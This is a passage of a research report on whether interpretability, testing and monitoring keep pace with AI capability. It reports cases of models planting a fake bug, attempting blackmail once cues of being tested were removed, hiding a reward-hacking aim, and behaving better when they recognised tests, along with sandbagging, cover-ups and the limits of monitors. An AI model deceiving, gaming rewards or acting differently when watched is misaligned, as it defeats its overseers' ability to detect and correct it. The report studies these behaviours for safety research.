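By 2024, many researchers had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts that neurons mix together. At each layer, a language model represents the current token as a long list of numbers, its activations. An autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild this list from a dictionary of fixed patterns:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

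Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a pattern and each z is the strength of that pattern for this token. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. Training adjusts the patterns to minimize the squared difference between the rebuilt list and the real one.

The autoencoder is "sparse" because it allows only a few strengths to be nonzero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Without a limit, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly using meaningless patterns. With k set to 32, it has to describe each token with 32 patterns, and it does this best when each pattern matches something that recurs in many texts. A researcher can then examine 32 patterns, some of which may be recognisable concepts, instead of thousands of mixed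 numbers.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly. This is direct evidence that decomposing larger models takes more resources.

Counting latents can exaggerate how many features researchers have found, because some latents are dead, meaning they never activate. In GPT-4's autoencoder, 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues note that an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. That autoencoder appears to be the source of Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If so, the share of a billion features that researchers have found is closer to 1% than 3%.

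Scoring also gets harder as the patterns become more specific. In the 2023 work, one neuron activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored well. That explanation covered every case where the neuron activated, and the scoring gave little penalty for predicting activations that didn't occur. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem becomes more severe as autoencoders grow.

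### Understanding measured in training compute

To test how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older method, which compares the increase in loss from using the rebuilt activations with the increase from setting the activations to zero. For example, if a model's loss is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12, an autoencoder that raises it to 2.18 has avoided 98.2% of the increase. But an increase of 0.18 can represent a large drop in ability. On OpenAI's published record, which uses different text, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08.

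The 10% figure is one of the few attempts to measure understanding and capability in the same unit, the computing power used for training. GPT-4 is at 100% and the captured version at 10%. If researchers later got 10% again on a model trained with ten times as much computing power, the captured amount would also have grown tenfold. If the computing power used to train leading models doubles every six months, as total computing power does in Gan's model, 10% also corresponds to a lag of about 20 months.

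However, the unit measures what the autoencoder can copy, not what people understand. The result could be obtained without anyone interpreting any of the 16 million latents, and it covers only one layer of GPT-4. More accurate copying also doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has learned better concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. One design rebuilt the data more accurately by exploiting noise, without learning those features.

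The 10% can also make the shortfall look larger than it is, because extra computing power has diminishing returns. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a series of small models whose loss fell by about 13% for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only about 15% higher. An average loss also doesn't show which abilities disappeared. An autoencoder could copy ordinary grammar almost perfectly but miss the rare pattern that distinguishes an honest answer from a deceptive one.

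### Building models with smaller circuits

Developers can train a model to be easier to read instead of decomposing a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. Weights are the parameters that connect parts of a network, so a zero weight means no connection. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

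The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program removed as much of the network as it could while keeping the loss on that task at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removed a part by fixing its activation at its average value. The remaining parts form the task's circuit, and the circuit's size is the number of connections left. The overall measure is the geometric mean of circuit size across the 20 tasks, where a smaller mean indicates a more interpretable model.

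The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Holding the loss constant makes the comparison fair, since a circuit could otherwise be small just because it did the task badly. The circuit for closing quotation marks needed only nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text.

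Among models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises pretraining loss, so capability trades off against interpretability. Larger models improve this tradeoff, with smaller circuits at the same loss. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed while the model grows, both loss and circuit size fall. The same number of connections is then spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

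The researchers also used one of their explanations to predict a failure. They had worked out that, for one task, the model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a neuron.

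But these models are very small, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers don't expect sparse models to reach the capability of leading models, though they hope to build one as capable as GPT-3.

The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they picked because the circuits looked simple. Each one took a researcher about a day. The parts that count brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought they would struggle to trace that circuit without already knowing the task. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

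Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Building models around named concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, found a way to build in some interpretability with much less compute. Just before their model produces its output, its activations pass through a layer with more than 33,000 named concepts. The layer also contains unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a separate channel carries whatever the concepts miss. The largest version, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much compute.

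All four of the company's interpretability measures improved as training compute increased over a thousandfold range. The researchers then used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results, once from compute alone and once from its number of parameters and training tokens. Three of the measures are below. The fourth, the error in detecting concepts, matched both predictions.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
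|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output that comes from the concept layer | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Madsen and colleagues present the overlap as better than predicted, which is true if the prediction uses compute alone. It was 2.5 times too high by the other formula, which fitted the small models more closely. The overlap had risen sharply in the last third of pretraining, which hadn't happened in smaller trials. At that stage, about a third of the concepts tested also failed to activate when the team tried to switch them on. The team then trained the model further to address both problems.

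The 87.6% in the first row includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that people can explain that much of the output. The concept layer also comes after the main network, so it can show that the concept "tax law" raised the probability of a word, but not how the network computed that tax law was relevant. Steerling-8B is good evidence that developers can make larger models easier to read in some respects if they plan for it. But the company designed both the model and the measures, and the improvement doesn't apply to models that other developers train in the usual way.

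### Benchmarks that could track progress

These experiments use different measures, so their results don't form a trend, though a standard benchmark could provide one. *SAEBench* (2025) is a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One checks whether a few latents are enough to identify an attribute such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Others check whether researchers can use latents to remove knowledge from a model or stop it relying on a misleading clue.

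All of these tests are indirect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, defines an autoencoder's quality as how well its latents match meaningful features, and describes the benchmark's six metrics as proxies for that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider existing benchmarks based on language models too noisy to distinguish better autoencoder designs from worse ones. That much noise would also make it hard to detect a year's progress. Their replacement solves this problem by using artificial data with known features, but it can't show whether real models are becoming harder to explain.

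The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) comes closer to a time series. It covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. In the first, a method must find the parts of a model that matter most for a task, and it scores well if a small circuit of those parts preserves the model's behaviour. In the second, a method must find where the model stores a particular piece of information, and researchers check the answer by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes as expected. When the benchmark came out in April 2025, features from sparse autoencoders did no better on the second track than neurons.

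Scores had risen by November. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, and that more flexible methods brought "substantial improvements" on the second track. Techniques had improved in about seven months, but to test whether understanding keeps pace with capability, researchers would also have to run the benchmark on each new generation of models and check whether scores fall. Otherwise, methods could keep improving on the same five models while the newest ones became harder to explain.

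### Whether better explainers make up for scale

Bills and colleagues hoped that explanations would improve as the AI models writing them improved. So far, the clearest gain is in cost. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also found the explanations similar to those people write. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the largest open models of the time could have hundreds of millions of features, or billions. At EleutherAI's price, a billion explanations would cost about $870,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

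Quality has improved too, at least for labels. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had models explain their own features. Without changing the model, they trained a small adapter that converts an internal pattern into a form the model can read as if it were a word, then asked the model what the word meant. To score a label, they had a model write texts that matched it and counted how often those texts activated the feature.

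One feature activated on 2% of the texts matching its original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet". The adapter's label, about event listeners and callback functions, scored 100%. Pepper and colleagues chose that example because it was striking, but the averages also favoured the adapter. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the adapter's labels scored 70%, compared with 50% for the original labels and 60% for a set that included paraphrases of them. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the adapter's labels scored 59% and the set with paraphrases 56%. The adapter's lead over that set was 10 points on the larger model and 3 points on the smaller one, although the two tests used different features.

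Another experiment tested whether this was just general ability. Four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had to identify a topic from their own internal activations. For comparison, each model also described the topic without naming it, to show how much it could express about the topic at all. Larger models were better at reading their activations, and the gap between the two scores shrank. It shrank partly because the comparison scores stopped rising at a middle size, but activation reading was still improving at 72 billion parameters.

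Reading a model's unstated reasoning is more useful than labelling features, but harder. When asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, an 8-billion-parameter model answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter found the unstated intermediate answer in 91% of 500 such questions, compared with 56% without training. However, a question counted as solved if any description, from any layer and any position in the text, contained that answer. Among questions solved both with and without training, only about 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained it. A researcher who didn't already know to look for Plato could easily miss him. The method also relies on the model's account of itself, and Pepper and colleagues warn that a model might learn to give misleading accounts.

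These experiments suggest that scale doesn't necessarily make the individual parts of a model harder to label. In 2023, explanation scores for neurons fell as models grew, but a single neuron can respond to several concepts, and later results with other units and better explainers are more encouraging. Larger models do have more parts to label, as the GPT-4 autoencoder showed, though cheaper AI explainers can probably handle much of the extra labelling. None of these experiments shows that they can also handle the harder work of explaining how millions of parts combine to produce a model's behaviour.

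Most of these tests also keep the task the same while the model grows. A larger model may close quotation marks with a neater circuit than a smaller one, but people most need explanations of what only the larger model can do, such as finding a proof or planning an attack on another company's computers.

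## What interpretability has delivered on the most capable models

Since 2024, researchers have applied several interpretability methods to commercial models, mostly Anthropic's Claude. They have explained many specific behaviours, and by 2026 they were using some of the methods to check models before release. But none of the main studies measured what share of a model's behaviour anyone could explain, and many of the models they studied were not the most capable of their time.

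### Features and attribution graphs

In May 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in a family of three. Amodei recalls the best-known test of these features, in which researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The test showed that the feature influences what the model writes, which can't be learned from the feature's label alone.

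The next step was to connect features into an explanation of a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using diagrams called attribution graphs. The researchers built a copy of the model in which readable features replaced some of the internal computations. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then dropped the weakest links, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" pattern with the "California" pattern in the question about Dallas, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

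The researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a success rate, but it doesn't measure the share of Claude's behaviour that the graphs can explain, because the researchers chose the prompts. The examples they published are also mostly successes. Even a good graph leaves out some of the computation, including what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Each graph also explains only one output token, while an agent working on a long task may write tens of thousands.

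### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't trace a computation step by step. It gives a quick reading of the concepts active at one point inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the method, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in its activations would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

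J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

J is a large grid of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the model's last step, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would make the model more likely to produce, on average, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates the general meaning of an activation pattern from its use in any one prompt.

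In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In another test, the model was about to name soccer as the sport it had chosen. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model output "rugby".

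The lens captures a small but influential part of the activations. The researchers split the patterns for various concepts into a part the lens can read, typically 6% to 7% of each pattern's variance, and the rest. When they swapped only the readable part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Across all activations, the readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the lens explains.

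The lens has been most useful for finding things a model doesn't write down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" when its plan changed and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception.

Another test put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words like "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 tokens related to testing and fiction. After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explained only part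 of its good behaviour.

The researchers also used their account to make a prediction. If a model reasons silently with concepts it could put into words, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when uninterrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked to pause mid-task, then tested it, without a pause, on reporting progress after an agent had faked a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 ethics-related patterns brought the score back up to 0.22.

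The J-lens still misses a lot, partly because it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. It lists these concepts without showing how they relate, so a person who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess the connection. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often that happens. A well-practised bad behaviour might also bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads, so the researchers don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

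Outsiders have checked some of this work. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote commentaries on the paper. Anthropic revised it partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, who both study consciousness in the brain. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also wrote a commentary and replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because they don't have its parameters.

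An improved version, the J++ lens, followed in October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text add noise to the J-lens's average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting, but they released code that others can use to test the method on open models.

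*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in whole sentences instead of single words. One copy of a model writes the description, and a second copy rebuilds the activations from it. Training rewards accurate reconstructions but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative during training. Anthropic used the method to check Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. Sentences can express more than a list of words, but they can also include things that aren't in the activations.

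### How long after release the analyses came

The table counts the months from a model's public release to a published analysis of its internals. A proper measure of lag would use the date when understanding of each model reached the same fixed standard, but no such standard exists for these models. The table includes OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Analysis published | Lag in months | What the analysis provided |
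|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 | A dictionary of patterns for one layer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 3 | Millions of features |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | March 2025 | 5 | Diagrams for selected prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 | Written descriptions of activations |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 | Words from the J-lens |

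The lags for Claude are all under a year, but they are weak evidence that interpretability is keeping close to the frontier. Each row uses a different standard, because researchers publish when a new method produces something interesting. If the standard is a full explanation, all of these lags are still growing, and Claude 3 Sonnet's had reached 33 months by December 2026.

The lags also look short because every row describes a company studying its own model. Nobody else had the parameters needed to do the same work, so an outside researcher has to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability before starting.

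If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost sixfold in nine months. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time the J-lens paper appeared, and the researchers had used the lens on both, though less extensively.

For narrower purposes, the true lag can be shorter than the table suggests, or even negative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found a hidden tendency before the public could use the model, though they were far from fully understanding how it works.

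### Auditing exercises

Auditing exercises measure such practical successes more systematically. One team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Since the first team knows the flaw, it can check the other teams' answers instead of relying on how convincing their explanations sound.

In the best-known exercise, from March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model also learned to hide its aim from users. Jermyn, an Anthropic researcher, says the investigators were not told about the aim. Three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

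That is a success rate of 100% with access and 0% without, but only one team lacked access. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the team without it. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their results don't show how much interpretability contributed. Amodei says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

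In 2026, the researchers who developed the J-lens tried it on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even for unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when they used the J-lens on a version of the model without the hidden aim, or when they used an older lens on the model with it. But the researchers already knew about the hidden aim and were checking for those two words. Investigators who didn't know about it would have had to notice them among ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant".

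Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test, an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed those using the comparison methods, and could also succeed without the training data. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 exercise that examining a model's internals is useful.

Some flaws are still hard to find. In a similar game, neither questioning the models nor applying simple methods to their internals could consistently distinguish models that deliberately did badly on tests from models that were just weak.

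These results don't yet form a trend. The 2025 exercise used teams of people and the 2026 benchmark uses AI agents, so a higher success rate could come from more capable investigators rather than better interpretability. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in safety benchmarks, where better scores can reflect general ability. To measure a trend, researchers could plant comparable flaws in each new generation of models and give the same investigators access to the models' internals in only half the trials. The difference in success rates would measure how much interpretability helps. Even then, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

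### Why two leading teams changed their goals

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that their interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now starts from a practical problem, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and measures progress on a version of that problem it can study today. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes.

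One reason was the team's disappointment with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but it couldn't say what a given error meant for understanding. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and by and large they didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but they did no better at revealing Sonnet 4.5's behaviour outside tests than a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

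The other reason was that models had changed. They now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested. They also work as agents and reason at length, which most existing methods handle badly. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that full reverse engineering could succeed with more time, but they think an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on practical problems.

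Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

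Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the need for interpretability than with disappointment in it. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People need to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch from a model's written reasoning, which makes methods that read its internals more urgent.

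The shift is consistent with Anthropic's target for 2027, which was to detect most problems in models reliably. That target never required a full explanation of how the models work.

### The case for full explanation

Other researchers think the field is giving up too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most neurons make sense once people study them properly. As a neuron develops, it adds related meanings. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron had combined unrelated concepts.

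In 2023, OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's more recent preliminary estimate is that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could study a network's neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

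Cammarata warns against relying on a single score, because the percentages depend on the cutoff below which an activation is ignored and on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

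Other work gives the idea some support. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will activate. As part of an Anthropic programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

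One commenter objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, or that they would have got far by considering only plans that paid off within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A third, a long-standing critic of interpretability, thought the field's disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

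*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, only research that does so will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The team's success with Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk, because subtracting one pattern solved an urgent problem without anyone needing to know how the model recognises a test.

### Whether a new goal means falling behind

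Understanding has fallen behind capability when measured against the original goal of fully explaining a model. Nobody has fully explained any of the Claude models in the table, companies keep releasing more capable ones, and two of the leading teams have moved much of their effort to other work. Success at finding planted flaws doesn't narrow this gap, because it is a different goal from full explanation.

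Progress toward the original goal was hard to measure, though, because there were no agreed intermediate points. A team could halve an autoencoder's error without knowing whether it was much closer to explaining the model. An audit has a right answer, so a failed one shows that the investigators missed something. Progress toward the new goals is therefore easier to measure, as long as nobody combines the old and new results into a single record.

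Nanda suggested a standard between the two in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. He argued that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to help people muddle through if they also use other methods. A fixed target like this could allow researchers to measure the lag for one model after another. But scoring a model against it would require a complete list of the concepts the model was using at a given moment, and for a commercial model only something close to the original project could supply that list.

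## Whether tests and monitoring still work on the strongest models

Companies can't yet explain their models well enough to rely on interpretability alone, so they judge them mainly by testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards. Both methods can become less reliable as models improve. A test that distinguished between last year's models may be too easy for this year's, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Recording where these methods stop working therefore helps show whether understanding is keeping pace with capability.

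### When a model passes most of the test

A time-horizon estimate needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. If a model passes nearly every one-hour task and fails nearly every ten-hour task, its horizon must be between one and ten hours. But if it also passes most ten-hour tasks and the test has few longer ones, the results can barely distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 60.

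By early 2026, METR's test suite was short of headroom, the distance between a model's ability and the hardest tasks in the test. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

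The table shows how METR's 95% confidence intervals changed over successive models. The last column divides the upper limit by the lower one.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 5 min to 4 h 25 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 4.7 |
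| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 6 h 36 min | 3 h 20 min to 17 h 30 min | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 12.5 |

The interval for GPT-5.2 is narrower than the one for Opus 4.5, partly because METR had enlarged its task suite in between. But Opus 4.6, which joined METR's chart 16 days after GPT-5.2, has the widest interval of the five. Its lower limit is still almost three times that of Opus 4.5, which is good evidence of progress. Its upper limit mostly reflects the shortage of long tasks.

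Because there are so few long tasks, each one can strongly affect a model's estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. METR later lowered the estimate to 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake that had affected the newest models most.

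Very easy tasks can also distort the result. A model that occasionally fails a trivial task gets a flatter fitted curve, which can cross 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

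The choice of tasks can have an even larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%. Training on the public tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that involve making a program perform better. Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks every time, while Opus 4.5 never solved it. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

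The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are more likely to be too high than too low, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

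### Why the trend is more reliable than the latest reading

These errors affect the growth rate much less than they affect individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

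If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves too. A rise from 1 hour to 27 hours becomes a rise from 30 minutes to 13.5 hours, which is still 27-fold. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether this happened without more data from METR.

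Equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increased with human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the relation was close to linear, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons among the newest ones.

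Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that horizons are growing quickly, but less confident about any single jump. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration around Opus 4.6 could have been real or a statistical artefact. This uncertainty would matter a lot under a rule that required stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, because METR's February 2026 interval for Opus 4.6 included horizons well below and well above that threshold.

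### What harder tasks restored

In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced harder tasks that extended the measurable range beyond METR's old limit of 16 hours. These tasks restored some room to measure further improvement on work that a program can score.

Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Human performance is a useful standard while models fall short of it. If two models both write a faster program than any of the people did, comparing them with people doesn't show which model is better, so evaluators have to compare the programs directly.

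Models have more room to improve on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the central question is how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But tests of open-ended work depend on expert graders, who may disagree or miss a flaw.

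Longer tasks also take longer to prepare. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, Lee reports, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks with two people on each would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and cost at least $800,000. METR could hire many people at once, but experienced programmers may not want to leave their jobs for a month to take a test. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 160 hours in about nine months.

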